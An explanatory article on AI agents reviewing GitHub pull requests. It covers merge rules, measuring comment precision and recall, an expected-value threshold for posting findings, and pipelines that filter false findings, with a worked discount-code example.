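# AI code review on pull requests: when the reviewer should comment, approve or stay silent, and how to measure its usefulness

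## What an AI agent does when it reviews a pull request

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it joins the shared code. On GitHub, a website where teams store and discuss their code, the author proposes the change as a pull request, a set of edits with a description, which other people can read, comment on and accept. Teams review code to find problems before they reach users and to keep members familiar with their own code, according to Wang's *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026). Review takes a lot of time, and a reviewer agent is an AI system that takes over some of the reading. It reads the pull request, may search the rest of the repository (the project's store of code) and run code, and returns a list of problems, a judgement on the whole change, or both. GitHub's own agent, Copilot code review, does more than one in five code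 reviews on the site, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*.

Code review has become a pressing problem because coding agents now produce changes faster than people can read them. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, merged about 2,500 changes a day on average in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September. The September figure is probably closer to a record than an average, because the company's chart, as described in Willison's *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026), shows about 17,000 a day early in the month and a peak of 30,401 on September 9. In January, the company merged about 1,000 changes each weekday. Claude writes about 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, according to its deputy security chief, Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams,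 Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of diffs, Meta's term for proposed changes, rose 51% per developer per month in a year, and that AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the rise. The diffs that people merged also got larger, by 105.9% in lines of code. If both figures hold for the same diffs, each developer's output in lines roughly tripled. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting.

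### From opening to merge

Suppose an online shop wants to tell customers when a discount code has expired. Until now its program has treated an expired code like a misspelt one, with no discount and no explanation. A developer makes a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main version alone, edits a few files there and opens a pull request. GitHub shows the diff, the lines that the change adds, removes or alters. Its central part looks like this:

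```diff
 def discount_rate(code):
+    if code in EXPIRED:
+        return None
     return RATES.get(code, 0)
```

The plus signs mark new lines. The function used to return a number for every code, such as 0.2 for a 20% discount, or 0 for a code missing from the table. Now it returns None, which in Python means "no value", for codes on a list of expired ones. The developer also changed the shopping cart page to show a message when it gets None, and wrote a test for the new behaviour.

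Opening the pull request starts the automated tests. Their results appear on the page as status checks. GitHub's *Status checks* explains that these show whether a commit (a saved batch of edits) meets the repository's conditions. All the tests pass. GitHub also asks the payments team for a review, because a file called CODEOWNERS names that team as responsible for the folder. GitHub's *About code owners* explains that a repository can also be set to block a merge until an owner approves the change, and that one owner's approval is then enough. The shop has turned this rule on, which makes the payments team's approval a required approval, meaning that no one can merge the change without it.

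A reviewer agent also reads the change. It comments that the checkout page, which the diff does not touch, calls the same function and will crash on None. The developer pushes a fix, and the tests start again because a required check has to pass on the latest commit, according to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*. If someone had already approved the pull request, the push could also have cancelled that approval. An optional repository setting does this to stop people from adding unreviewed code to a pull request that is already approved.

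A payments engineer reads the new version and approves it. The change enters a merge queue, which reruns the checks with the change applied to the latest version of the main branch, and then GitHub merges it.

Three weeks later the shop reissues an old code for a sale. The code is now in both tables and the function checks EXPIRED first, so customers with a valid code are told it has expired. An engineer reverts the change, undoing it in the main version. The fault was visible in the four lines above, but the tests, the agent and the payments engineer all missed it.

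### Which actions can stop a merge

A reviewer can comment, approve or request changes, according to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*. A program with write access can also report a status check. The branch's rules, which GitHub's *About protected branches* describes, determine how each of these affects the merge.

| Action | Effect on the merge |
|---|---|
| Comment | None, unless the rules demand that people resolve every comment first |
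| Approve | Counts toward the required approvals if the reviewer has write access |
| Request changes | Under a rule that requires reviews, a request from someone with admin permissions blocks the merge until that person approves or someone with write access dismisses the review |
| Check ends as success, neutral or skipped | Satisfies a rule that requires the check |
| Check ends as failure | Blocks the merge if the rules require the check; otherwise only a warning |
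| Check never reports a result | Blocks the merge if the rules require the check |

A neutral result counts as a pass, so an agent whose check always ends neutral cannot block a merge. The check in Anthropic's *Code Review* ends neutral by design, whether the agents find serious bugs, they find none, or the run crashes or times out, so nobody can judge the code from the check's colour. A team that wants serious findings to block a merge has to write its own rule using the counts in the check's output. Anthropic's Claude Code team, which builds the company's coding tool, is stricter with its own code. Wang describes how open findings from the team's code review or security review block the merge.

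Comments can block a merge without anyone intending it. If a repository's settings require people to resolve every comment before merging, an agent's comment about a variable name blocks the merge until someone resolves it.

The rules also have gaps that matter more once programs take part. By default, they do not apply to people with admin permissions. Any person or program with write access can set the result of any check, unless the rule accepts that result only from a specific app.

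### The agent's run

A review starts when someone opens a pull request, pushes new commits to it, or asks for a review in a comment. It can also start before the pull request exists, as it does on the Claude Code team, where a second agent reads the diff. The agent is given the diff and its description, and often other context. Copilot also reads linked issues (the reports and requests that led to the change), so it can point out code that looks sound but does not do what the project asked for. Teams can add standing instructions, which Anthropic's product takes from a file named REVIEW.md and gives to every agent in the review. A team might use this file to exclude machine-generated files or to have every database query checked for leaks between customers.

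The agent next searches the repository for code that the change affects. The discount diff shows only one function and one page, so the agent has to look for other places that call `discount_rate` to find the checkout page and its crash. GitHub rebuilt Copilot's reviewer to explore the repository this way, and positive feedback from developers rose by 8.1%. The new version plans its review of long pull requests and records problems as it reads, whereas the old one wrote up its results at the end and often lost what it had found early on.

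Some agents also run the code. Copilot gained a full set of command-line tools in September 2026, according to GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026), and can now build the program, run its tests and execute its own short scripts behind a firewall. In the shop's case, a script that sends an expired code through checkout would trigger the crash and confirm the bug. In GitHub's experiments, these tools led to more high-severity findings and fewer trivial ones, though the company gave no figures.

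An AI reviewer often consists of several agents. Anthropic's product runs several in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A further step checks the problems they find against the code's actual behaviour to remove false positives. The system then merges duplicates, ranks the remaining problems by severity and attaches them to the relevant lines. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. Copilot's "Balanced" setting uses three reviewer models and another that combines their results, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), a release note of November 6. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) of November 17 describes a newer setting that matches the depth of the review to the pull request and gives routine changes a quick pass.

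There is some evidence that several agents review better than one. When GitHub replaced the single agent in Copilot's "Lite" setting with a group, developers addressed on average 47% more comments per review about high-severity problems, 31% more about medium-severity problems and 11% more about low-severity problems. The cost of a review fell by about 8%. However, developers may have addressed more comments simply because the group posted more, and GitHub did not publish the total number posted.

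### Two decisions: what to post and what to conclude

A run ends with a list of findings. A finding is a suspected problem, usually with a location and a severity, and it becomes a comment only if the system posts it on the pull request. The system may also give a verdict on the whole change: approve it, block it, or pass it to a human.

Whether to comment on a pull request and whether to approve it are separate decisions. A pull request can receive five comments and still be fit to merge if all five are minor. Anthropic's product has a severity level, "Nit", for problems worth fixing that should not block a merge, and another for bugs that were in the code before the change. An agent may also find no bug in a change and still have good reason not to approve it. Meta uses one agent both to write comments for authors and to give accept or reject decisions to RADAR, a system that merges low-risk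 changes without a human reviewer. Adams and colleagues list substantial structural change among the signals that rule out automatic acceptance, and a large restructuring can trigger that signal without containing a known error.

Other companies keep the decisions separate in their products. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that each Copilot review now assesses whether the pull request is ready to approve, but this assessment doesn't affect the merge unless an administrator has allowed Copilot to approve. Anthropic has a second product for approval decisions, currently in public beta, which applies a team's written policy on who must approve what and can post an approving review. It is separate from Anthropic's code review product, and Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* warns that Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed unless the team's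 policy requires a review to pass first.

The mistakes have different costs as well. A needless comment takes a few minutes of somebody's attention, while a wrong approval lets a defect through. Each decision therefore needs its own measures. For comments, the possible outcomes are these:

| | Real problem, worth acting on | No such problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent posts a comment** | Useful comment | False alarm |
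| **Agent posts nothing** | Missed problem | Correct silence |

Precision is the share of posted comments that are correct and worth acting on: useful comments divided by useful comments plus false alarms. Recall is the share of real problems that the agent reports: useful comments divided by useful comments plus missed problems. Suppose the agent at the shop had posted a second comment, warning that customers who type a code in small letters would lose their discount, when in fact both pages convert codes to capitals first. One of its two comments was then right, a precision of 50%. It reported the crash and missed the reissued code, so its recall was 50% too. (Rates like these only mean something over many pull requests.)

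Precision is much easier to measure than recall, because someone can go through the comments and judge them. Recall requires a list of every real problem in the change, and at the shop nobody knew about the reissued code for three weeks. The fourth cell can't be filled in, because nobody can count the non-problems an agent didn't comment on.

Verdicts are simpler to tabulate, since each change gets exactly one:

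| | Good change | Bad change |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent approves** | Correct approval | False approval |
| **Agent does not approve** | False block | Correct refusal |

The false approval rate is the share of bad changes that the agent approves. The false block rate is the share of good changes that it refuses to approve. Passing a good change to a human counts as a refusal here, because a person then has to read it. An agent can get a false approval rate of zero by approving nothing, or a false block rate of zero by approving everything, so a team can learn little from one rate without the other.

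Both rates also depend on what a team calls a bad change. A crash at checkout clearly counts and a clumsy variable name does not, but the reissued code is harder to classify because it did no harm until the shop ran a sale. The defect rate among approvals, which is the share of approved changes that turn out to be bad, differs from the false approval rate because it also depends on how many bad changes are submitted.

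An agent can comment accurately and still give bad verdicts. One that posts a single comment a week and is right every time has a precision of 100%, but if it approves all the other changes, it may approve nearly all the bad ones.

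## Deciding which findings are worth a comment

A reviewer agent told to report every possible problem returns a long list, some of it wrong. Somebody then has to check every comment against the code, even the correct ones. In December 2025, OpenAI, which makes the coding agent Codex, published a simple rule for deciding which findings justify that work.

### The expected-value rule

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI trained a reviewer agent for Codex. They wanted the expected benefit of each comment to exceed its expected cost, which means posting a finding when

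```
p × C_saved  >  C_check + (1 − p) × C_false
```

Here p is the probability that the finding is correct, and C_saved is what the team saves by fixing the problem before the merge. C_check is the cost of working out whether the comment is right, which the reader pays in every case. C_false is the further damage if the comment is wrong, such as a needless change to the code. Collecting the terms with p on one side gives the lowest confidence at which a comment pays for itself:

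```
p* = (C_check + C_false) / (C_saved + C_false)
```

Suppose a comment takes 5 minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another 10. For a bug that would take up 120 minutes of the team's time after the merge, the threshold is 15/130, or about 12%. The agent should post a comment above that threshold even if it is probably wrong. For a nit that would save 6 minutes, the threshold is 15/16, or about 94%. For one that would save 4 minutes, the formula gives 107%, so the agent should never post it. Whenever fixing a problem saves less time than checking the comment takes, the comment loses time even if it is certainly correct. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a code comment in somebody's personal research notebook.

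These figures are guesses, and the checking time is easy to underestimate. Trębacz, in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, described several occasions when a comment from Codex looked wrong and it took an hour of digging to find that it was right. If checking takes an hour, the threshold for the 120-minute bug rises from 12% to 54%.

The probability is even harder to estimate, because it depends on the code as well as the reviewer. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six AI reviewers on short functions, some correct and some buggy. With a prompt that asked for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict, 12.1% of rejections would be of correct code if 30% of functions had bugs, and 34.7% if only 10% did. The share rises even though the reviewers are just as accurate, because they see more correct code that they can wrongly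 reject. By the same arithmetic, about 85% of rejections would be wrong if 1% of functions had bugs. A reviewer that is useful on a new prototype may therefore raise too many false alarms in a mature library with few bugs.

The threshold applies to each finding, while precision is an average over all posted comments. An agent that posts every finding with more than a 12% chance of being right will usually have a precision well above 12%, because many of its findings are much more likely to be right than that. Even when precision is 60%, there can be a group of comments that are almost never right. A team can find such a group by sorting comments by the agent's stated confidence and counting how many were right at each level.

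### When another agent reads the comments

Many authors now hand review comments to a coding agent, which checks them and makes the changes. Its time is cheap. The table below repeats the calculation with a checking cost equivalent to half a minute of human time, and with three different costs for a false alarm. (All the costs are invented for illustration.)

| Reader | Check | False alarm | Bug worth 120 min | Nit worth 6 min | Nit worth 4 min |
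|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5 min | 10 min | 12% | 94% | Never |
| Agent, same damage from a false alarm | 0.5 min | 10 min | 8% | 66% | 75% |
| Agent that usually dismisses false alarms | 0.5 min | 1 min | 1% | 21% | 30% |
| Agent that often acts on false alarms | 0.5 min | 30 min | 20% | 85% | 90% |

Easier checking alone lowers the threshold for the serious bug only from 12% to 8%. The threshold drops much further when false alarms also do less harm, which requires an agent that can recognise them. If the agent changes correct code in response to a false alarm, the threshold for the bug is higher than for a human reader.

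That last case is a concern. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes three agents working in sequence on programming tasks. One wrote the code, another reviewed it and a third acted on the comments. Adding the review made no statistically significant difference to the mean score, even though the reviewer raised legitimate problems.

*CRJudgeBench* (2026) measures more directly whether agents can recognise a plausible but wrong comment. It contains 1,199 review comments from real pull requests, of which experts labelled 764 trustworthy and 435 untrustworthy. The best judge, an agent trained for the task, was right on 76.6% of the 359 comments in the test set. Its base model, without that training, was right on 56.8%. If the test set has the same mix as the whole collection, calling every comment trustworthy would score about 64%. An untrained agent may therefore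 be a poor safeguard against a noisy reviewer, although a coding agent that can run the program's tests has evidence that a judge reading the code lacks.

When OpenAI trains models to write code, it favours recall in the automated checks that grade their work, whose output no person reads. Trębacz and colleagues accept that these checks are over-sensitive. The checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer on a real pull request has to infer what the developer wanted. OpenAI therefore trains the checks and the reviewer separately.

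### Trading precision against recall

Raising the threshold removes false alarms but also some real problems, so precision rises and recall falls. OpenAI's researchers could adjust this trade-off just by changing their reviewer's instructions, from asking for only the most critical and certain problems to asking for as many findings as possible. Trębacz calls the number of reported problems the "most basic knob".

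A better reviewer can catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms at the same time. GPT-5 did both when OpenAI gave it access to the whole repository and let it run code. A team should therefore make sure its agent has the context it needs before trading one goal for the other.

*OpenCodeReview* (2026) gives some idea of the size of the trade-off between precision and recall. It compares the OpenCodeReview reviewer with Claude Code, each running several models. OpenCodeReview had a precision of 25–38% and a recall of 12–20%. With two of the models, Claude Code had a higher recall, 23–29%, but a precision of only 7–8%. With a third, Claude 4.8 Opus, it had a precision of 16% and a recall of 13%, and many of the OpenCodeReview results were better on both measures.

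The expected-value rule can help a team choose between two such reviewers. Take figures from the middle of the ranges and a batch of changes with 100 known problems:

| | Quieter reviewer | Noisier reviewer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 30% | 7.5% | |
| Recall | 16% | 26% | |
| Comments posted | 53 | 347 | 293 |
| Real problems reported | 16 | 26 | 10 |

The noisier reviewer finds ten more problems and posts about 293 more comments, so each extra comment has about a 3.4% chance of being right. That is well below the 12% threshold for a person reading about a 120-minute bug, but above the 1% threshold for an agent that dismisses false alarms with little effort. The true chance is probably somewhat higher, because the benchmark counts a comment as correct only if it matches a problem on its list, and such lists are rarely complete.

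### Precision first or recall first

The argument for putting precision first is that a false alarm does more than waste the minutes somebody spends on it, because people who have read enough wrong comments stop reading the right ones. Suppose a reviewer posts ten useful comments a week, each of which saves 120 minutes if somebody reads it. If one false alarm lowers the share that people read by one percentage point for a week, 12 minutes of savings are lost. At three points, the loss is 36 minutes, and the threshold for commenting on a 120-minute bug rises to about 26%.

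Several large companies accept this argument. GitHub's motto for Copilot is "Silence is better than noise". OpenAI gave up some recall for a reviewer that developers would trust, and authors now change the code after about half of its comments. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who recalled that the first versions of a review bot were "super noisy and so people are going to ignore it". Another developer interviewed for the paper let an agent post comments on its own until colleagues complained, and now runs it privately and filters the results.

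*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a popular reviewer agent, to which developers had replied. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments and accepted 36.4%, and the rest led to discussion. Only 9% of the CodeRabbit comments that the researchers found had such replies. The rejection rate across all comments may be lower, because a developer who agrees with a comment can fix the code without replying. The comments date from September 2023 to September 2025, so current agents may also do better.

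The reasons for rejection fit the two sides of the rule. Developers rejected 35.8% of the comments about how the code works because they were invalid, meaning that p was too low. For comments about maintainability, the most common reason, at 31.6%, was that they didn't match the project's own practices. Many of these were presumably correct generally but worth little to that project.

Galstian (2026), in *Deep Code Review*, a guide from the coding-tool vendor Augment Code, argues for putting recall before precision when an agent reads the review comments first. In Galstian's account, vendors tuned their reviewers for precision because people read every comment. If an agent reads them first, a false alarm does less harm, but a missed bug still reaches production. Augment Code has a product to sell, and the argument depends on the agent's ability to dismiss false alarms.

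Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026, and roughly 1,000 to 1,200 answered each question about AI comments. The most common complaint was that the comments did not catch every important problem, which 54% experienced at least half the time. Verbose or complex comments came next at 53%, followed by nitpicking at 42%, too many comments at 39% and inaccuracy at 35%. A team that cuts nitpicking will please many of these developers, but if it also cuts uncertain bug reports, it will make the most common complaint worse.

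High stakes are the other reason to favour recall. If a payments bug would cause 40 hours of work, the formula gives a threshold of 0.6%. At that threshold, people would check about 160 comments, some 13 hours of work, for each real bug. Nobody would keep that up for long, and as readers lost patience, each false alarm would do more harm, which would raise the threshold. For security and payment code, it makes more sense to lower the threshold somewhat for comments on the pull request and send the less likely findings to an agent or a specialist who can test them.

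Whether a finding is worth a comment also depends on who will read it. In a discussion of AI review for the Linux kernel, a commenter on the news site LWN (2026) reported that most developers found the rate of false alarms acceptable, and that the AI reviewer had found six things worth changing in the commenter's own recent patches. The commenter thought the reports were worth reading for developers who write complex changes, but not yet ready for maintainers, who have to handle everybody's patches. A patch's author already knows the code and can check a comment faster than a maintainer can.

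| | Favours precision | Favours recall |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader** | A maintainer with a long queue | The author, or an agent that can test each claim |
| **Cost of a missed bug** | A quick revert | Stolen data or money, or damage that a revert cannot undo |
| **Later safeguards** | Thorough tests and a careful human review | Little or nothing between the agent and the users |
| **Share of changes with bugs** | Low | High |

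### Do noisy comments stop changes from merging?

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Ferdous and two co-authors, 2026) seems to show that noisy reviewers do measurable harm. The study examined 3,109 pull requests from a collection of changes written by AI coding agents on GitHub. It compared those on which only bots had commented with those on which only people had, excluding any that a reviewer had formally approved, sent back or dismissed.

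| | Only bots commented | Only people commented |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 281 | 1,176 |
| Merged | 45.2% | 68.4% |
| Closed without a merge | 34.9% | 21.6% |
| Still open | 19.9% | 10.0% |

The researchers then looked for noise in the 98 bot-only pull requests that had closed without a merge. They counted a comment as signal if it concerned one of two groups of problems, which they identified by keywords and then checked by hand. The first group covers crashes and other runtime errors, failed compilation, changes that break other programs, and security holes. The second covers architecture, performance and maintainability. The signal ratio, the share of all comments that counted as signal, was 30% or less in 59 of the 98 pull requests, and 12 of the 13 bots averaged below 60%. The researchers conclude that low signal contributes substantially to abandonment.

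The data do not support that conclusion, and the researchers concede that correlation does not imply causation. They did not measure the signal ratio in the 127 bot-only pull requests that were merged, which may have been just as noisy.

Neglect could be a simpler explanation for the difference in merge rates. A team can set a bot to review every pull request, whereas people may comment only on the changes that interest them. A change that nobody wants can then end up with only bot comments and no merge. A larger share of bot-only pull requests were still open, which fits this explanation. Some of the bots may also have been right, since a good reviewer should lower the merge rate of bad changes. To separate these explanations, someone would have to turn a bot on for a random half of pull requests and compare the outcomes.

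The measure of signal is also flawed because it depends mainly on what a comment is about. A comment warning the shop from the previous section that a reissued discount code would fail might count as noise, because it doesn't involve a crash or security hole. The bots are also a mixed group. GitHub's security scanner had the most pull requests, 36 of the 98, and Copilot came second with 24.

*CR-Bench* (2026) uses the same name for a different measure. It divides the number of correct bug reports and valid suggestions by the number of comments that are wrong, irrelevant or insignificant. A reviewer with six useful comments and four useless ones has a ratio of 1.5 on that measure. Chowdhury and Ferdous divide the useful comments by all comments, which gives 60%.

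### Google's limit of 10%

Static analysis tools, which look for known patterns of bugs without running the program, were flooding developers with warnings before AI reviewers existed. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes three failed attempts to introduce one such tool, FindBugs. In 2006 Google put the tool's findings on a dashboard, which few engineers visited. In 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of these warnings, but only 16% of the warnings were fixed. Many were correct but not important enough to act on. Google then posted the findings as comments in code review, but stopped in 2011, partly because false positives had made developers lose confidence in the tool.

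Google's later system limited "effective false positives", defined as warnings after which the developer took no positive action, whether or not the warning was correct. Checks that could stop a program from compiling had to produce none, and checks shown in code review had to stay below 10%. Reviewers could click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each warning, and if an analyzer's ratio of complaints rose above 10%, the team disabled it until its authors had improved it. By January 2018, daily clicks had reached more than 5,000 on "Please fix" by reviewers and about 250 on "Not useful" by people in general.

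Sometimes a correct warning only needed clearer wording. About once a week, someone complained that a warning about a text-formatting function was wrong, even though it was correct. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the message to state which placeholder the function accepts.

Google's 10% limit on false alarms began as a somewhat arbitrary choice, according to a footnote in the article, which also reports that the limit suited developers and matched the practice of other companies. With the figures used above, a 90% confidence threshold is right for a problem worth about 7 minutes. That makes sense for style warnings and simple slips, but it would suppress many reports of serious bugs that are worth checking at much lower confidence. A team that adopts Google's limit for an AI reviewer should apply it to minor comments and allow more false alarms about serious bugs.

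### How teams move the threshold

Most products let a team set a minimum severity. On GitHub, Codex posts only findings it classes as P0 or P1, according to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*. Gemini Code Assist leaves out low-severity comments by default, and Google's *Customize Gemini Code Assist behavior in GitHub* explains how to change the level for a repository. The repository for Bazel, an open-source build tool, is set to "critical", the highest level.

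A severity setting filters findings by how much harm a problem would do, not by how likely it is to be real, so it lets through a speculative warning about a security hole but drops a minor correction that is certain to be right. To reduce false alarms, a team also has to filter by confidence or require evidence. Anthropic's command for reviewing code before a pull request exists has effort levels for this. The two lowest report only the findings that the agent is most confident in, while the higher ones cover more and include doubtful cases. In the REVIEW.md file, a team can require the agent to cite a file and line for any claim about how the code behaves. It can also limit the findings for a particular folder to those that are both severe and nearly certain.

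Limits on the number of comments are cruder. If a pull request had eight serious bugs, a limit of five comments would leave out at least three. Anthropic suggests capping only the nits, for example at five per review, and giving a count of the rest in the summary. It also suggests posting no new nits after the first review, so that a small fix doesn't go through repeated rounds of style comments. Copilot instead groups similar comments, so it suggests renaming a variable only once even if the name occurs many times, according to a May release note (GitHub, 2026).

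Instruction files can change which findings count as serious. Codex and, since June 2026, Copilot's reviewer both read AGENTS.md, a repository file with guidance for coding agents. A documentation team can use it to tell Codex to treat typos as P1, and Codex will then comment on them. Codex applies the AGENTS.md closest to each changed file, so the payments folder can have stricter rules than the rest of the repository. Everyone on the project shares these settings, which Google's experience suggests is wise. When Google let individual engineers customise FindBugs, people working on the same code saw different warnings.

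Instructions can improve an agent's recall for problems it could not otherwise know about. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) reports a test on changes that broke known project rules. Codex reported 98% of the required findings with the rules in AGENTS.md and 58.3% without them. A large gain is unsurprising, since some of the rules are impossible to guess from the code. OpenAI also tested harmless changes that resembled violations, but it did not publish a false-alarm rate for them. It found that broad instructions easily created noise. Anthropic warns that a long REVIEW.md weakens the rules that matter most.

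Srikanth recommends writing a few narrow rules, each with a safe way to comply, and testing them on three changes before relying on them. The shop could require any page that shows a price to handle an expired discount code, either by showing a message or by charging the full price. It would then open one pull request with a page that crashes on an expired code, one with a page that shows the message, and one that only changes the shipping address form. The agent should comment only on the first.

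## Removing false findings before they are posted

When Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, first handed a model a diff and asked it to find bugs, the model returned vague suggestions, invented syntax errors and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes how the company then put several steps between a suspicion and a comment. Anthropic, Atlassian and Cursor, which makes a coding editor, have built similar pipelines. The order varies, but the steps are roughly these:

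| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather context | The diff and its description | The same, plus related code, plans and rules | Leaves out the file that matters, or adds misleading material |
| Propose findings | The diff and its context | A long list of suspicions | Never suspects the real bug |
| Test each finding | One suspicion and the code | A decision to keep or reject it | Rejects a real bug or confirms a false one |
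| Merge duplicates | The surviving findings | One finding per problem | Folds two different bugs into one |
| Rank by severity | Separate findings | An ordered list | Misjudges the harm |
| Cut the list | The ordered list | The comments to post | Drops something the author needed |

The reviewer can lose real bugs at every step, and the losses compound. If it suspects 70% of the real bugs, keeps 90% of those after testing and posts 90% of what is left, its recall is only 57%.

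In the online shop example, `discount_rate` now returns None for an expired code. Suppose the reviewer identifies three possible bugs: the checkout page will crash on None, customers who type a code in lowercase will lose their discount, and a reissued code will still count as expired. The second is a false alarm, and the other two are real bugs.

### Gathering context

Most early AI reviewers saw only the diff and perhaps a few surrounding lines, which is fast but hides how a change affects the rest of the program. Trębacz and colleagues had people grade AI reviews of recent commits to popular open-source projects. With only the diff, GPT-5 made many high-impact comments but also raised many false alarms. It did better on both counts once it could search the repository and run code, and training a model for code review helped further. GPT-5 gained search and code execution together, so the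 comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

In the shop's code, the agent's search leads it to the checkout page, which supports one finding and counts against another. The page multiplies the price by the result of `discount_rate`, which fails when that result is None. It also converts codes to capitals, which is evidence against the reported bug with lowercase codes.

Some useful context is outside the code, in documents such as the project's written plan. Anthropic's guide to AI review gives the example of a web page that fetches the status of an insurance claim every time it redraws. A reviewer who saw only the diff could easily accept this, but the plan requires the page to store the status because the older system behind it allows only 50 requests a second.

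Atlassian's *Code Reviewer already knew the rules. We gave it history* describes a week-long experiment in March 2026 in which the company's AI reviewer received similar past pull requests and people's comments on them. Authors changed the code after 41.9% of the reviewer's comments, compared with 31.9% in the control group. Only 875 runs had both the old code and the old discussion, against 7,777 control runs, apparently because the system supplies history only when it finds a close match. Changes that closely resemble earlier ones may be easier to review anyway, so the true benefit of the history may be smaller.

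More context can also make a reviewer worse. Atlassian's earlier offline tests showed one statistically significant gain, which disappeared when it added history from other repositories, because the old changes referred to different files and frameworks. *AACR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI review, also found in its case studies that irrelevant retrieved material was a significant cause of wrong comments.

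### Proposing findings

No later step can restore a bug that the reviewer never suspected, so many products run several agents or several passes at this stage. Cloudflare uses up to seven specialists, for areas such as security, performance and documentation. Each has a list of things to report and a list of things to ignore, and the company thinks the second list provides most of the value. Its security agent, for example, must ignore theoretical risks that require unlikely preconditions. This rule removes a lot of speculation with little effort, but it can also remove real bugs. If the shop gave all its agents that rule, one of them might drop the finding about the reissued code before anything had tested it.

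Another method is to repeat the search and keep only the findings that recur. At launch, Cursor's reviewer, Bugbot, made eight passes over each diff, shuffling the order of the changes each time. Cursor then grouped similar bugs and used voting to discard any that only one pass had found. The table shows the effect of this voting if the passes are independent and two reports are enough to keep a finding.

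| Chance that a single pass reports it | Reported by at least one of eight | Reported by at least two of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 96% |
| 10% | 57% | 19% |
| 2% | 15% | 1% |

Voting works well against one-off mistakes, which belong in the bottom row. But it also removes most findings of subtle bugs that show up in only one pass in ten, and it does almost nothing about a mistake the model makes half the time.

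Splitting the work among specialised agents doesn't always help. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) compared a reviewer made of 18 specialised agents with a single agent whose prompt combined all 18 sets of instructions, and made a similar comparison with agents that could use tools. The single agents did about as well as the groups or better, at lower cost. The result may not carry over to current products, because the study used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. It also had other models grade the comments for qualities such as clarity and accuracy, and did not count how many known bugs each design found.

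### Testing each finding

Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) says that finding possible problems is now easy to parallelise, and that the bottleneck in security work is now checking, prioritising and fixing them. A verifier, the agent or model that checks a finding, starts from one claim instead of a whole diff, so it can look for the evidence that would confirm or refute it.

At the shop, the verifier tests the reported crash by sending an expired code through checkout. The program stops with an error, which confirms the finding. The verifier then enters a valid code in lowercase, gets the discount, and rejects that finding. For the reissued code, it compares the discount table with the list of expired codes, finds no code in both, and rejects that finding too.

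The last decision is wrong, even though the verifier read the tables correctly. The finding was about what would happen once the shop reissued a code, and the tables showed only that it had not done so yet. The verifier could have confirmed the bug by putting one code in both places and calling the function. It should have rejected the finding only if it found something that stops a code from being in both, and the shop had no such safeguard.

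A team can reduce such losses by letting the verifier mark a finding as unproven. The verifier would mark a finding confirmed if it can reproduce the failure, refuted if it can cite the code that makes the failure impossible, and unproven otherwise. The reviewer could post an unproven finding as a question if the possible harm is large enough. In this case, the developer would have read "Can a code ever be reissued?" and probably known the answer.

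Verifiers also confirm false findings, often because they can't see the information that would disprove them. Lin and colleagues describe a CodeRabbit warning that a page would keep loading more results forever. The developer replied that the server determines whether there is a next page, so the loading stops. A verifier with only the browser code would probably have confirmed the warning.

There is little public evidence on how much this step helps. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested the two filters in Atlassian's reviewer, Rovo Dev, by switching off each in turn. The filter that used GPT-4o-mini to check whether a comment was factually consistent with the change made almost no difference. The other, which predicted whether the author would act on the comment, made a large difference. However, the study measured success by how closely the comments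 matched those of human reviewers, so a filter could have removed false comments without improving the score much. The result also may not apply to a verifier that runs the program, which has much better evidence than a small model judging text.

### Merging and ranking

Two of the shop's agents may report the same crash in different words. One writes that checkout fails on None, and the other that `discount_rate` no longer always returns a number. The author needs only one comment. At Cloudflare, a coordinator agent merges such pairs, moves each finding to the best category and drops anything speculative. When unsure about a finding, it reads the source code. Cloudflare reserves its most capable models for the coordinator and uses cheaper ones for the specialist agents.

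Merging findings can hide a bug when two bugs have the same cause. Suppose the shop's receipts page also mishandled None. If the merged comment mentioned only checkout, the developer would fix that page and leave the receipts page broken. The merged finding should therefore list every place where the failure occurs.

Bugbot merged findings before validating them, so it checked each bug only once. Anthropic's product validates findings before merging them. This requires more checks when agents report the same bug, but it avoids attaching a false claim to a true one.

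Ranking findings requires judging their consequences, which the code only partly reveals. A crash on expired codes is urgent if hundreds of customers a day try one and minor if nobody does. Cloudflare defines its severity levels by harm. A "critical" finding will cause an outage or is exploitable, a "warning" is a measurable regression or concrete risk, and a "suggestion" is an improvement worth considering. In its published breakdown, about 5% of findings were critical and 55% were suggestions, so a team that posted only warnings and above would drop more than half of them.

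### Learning the cut from developers

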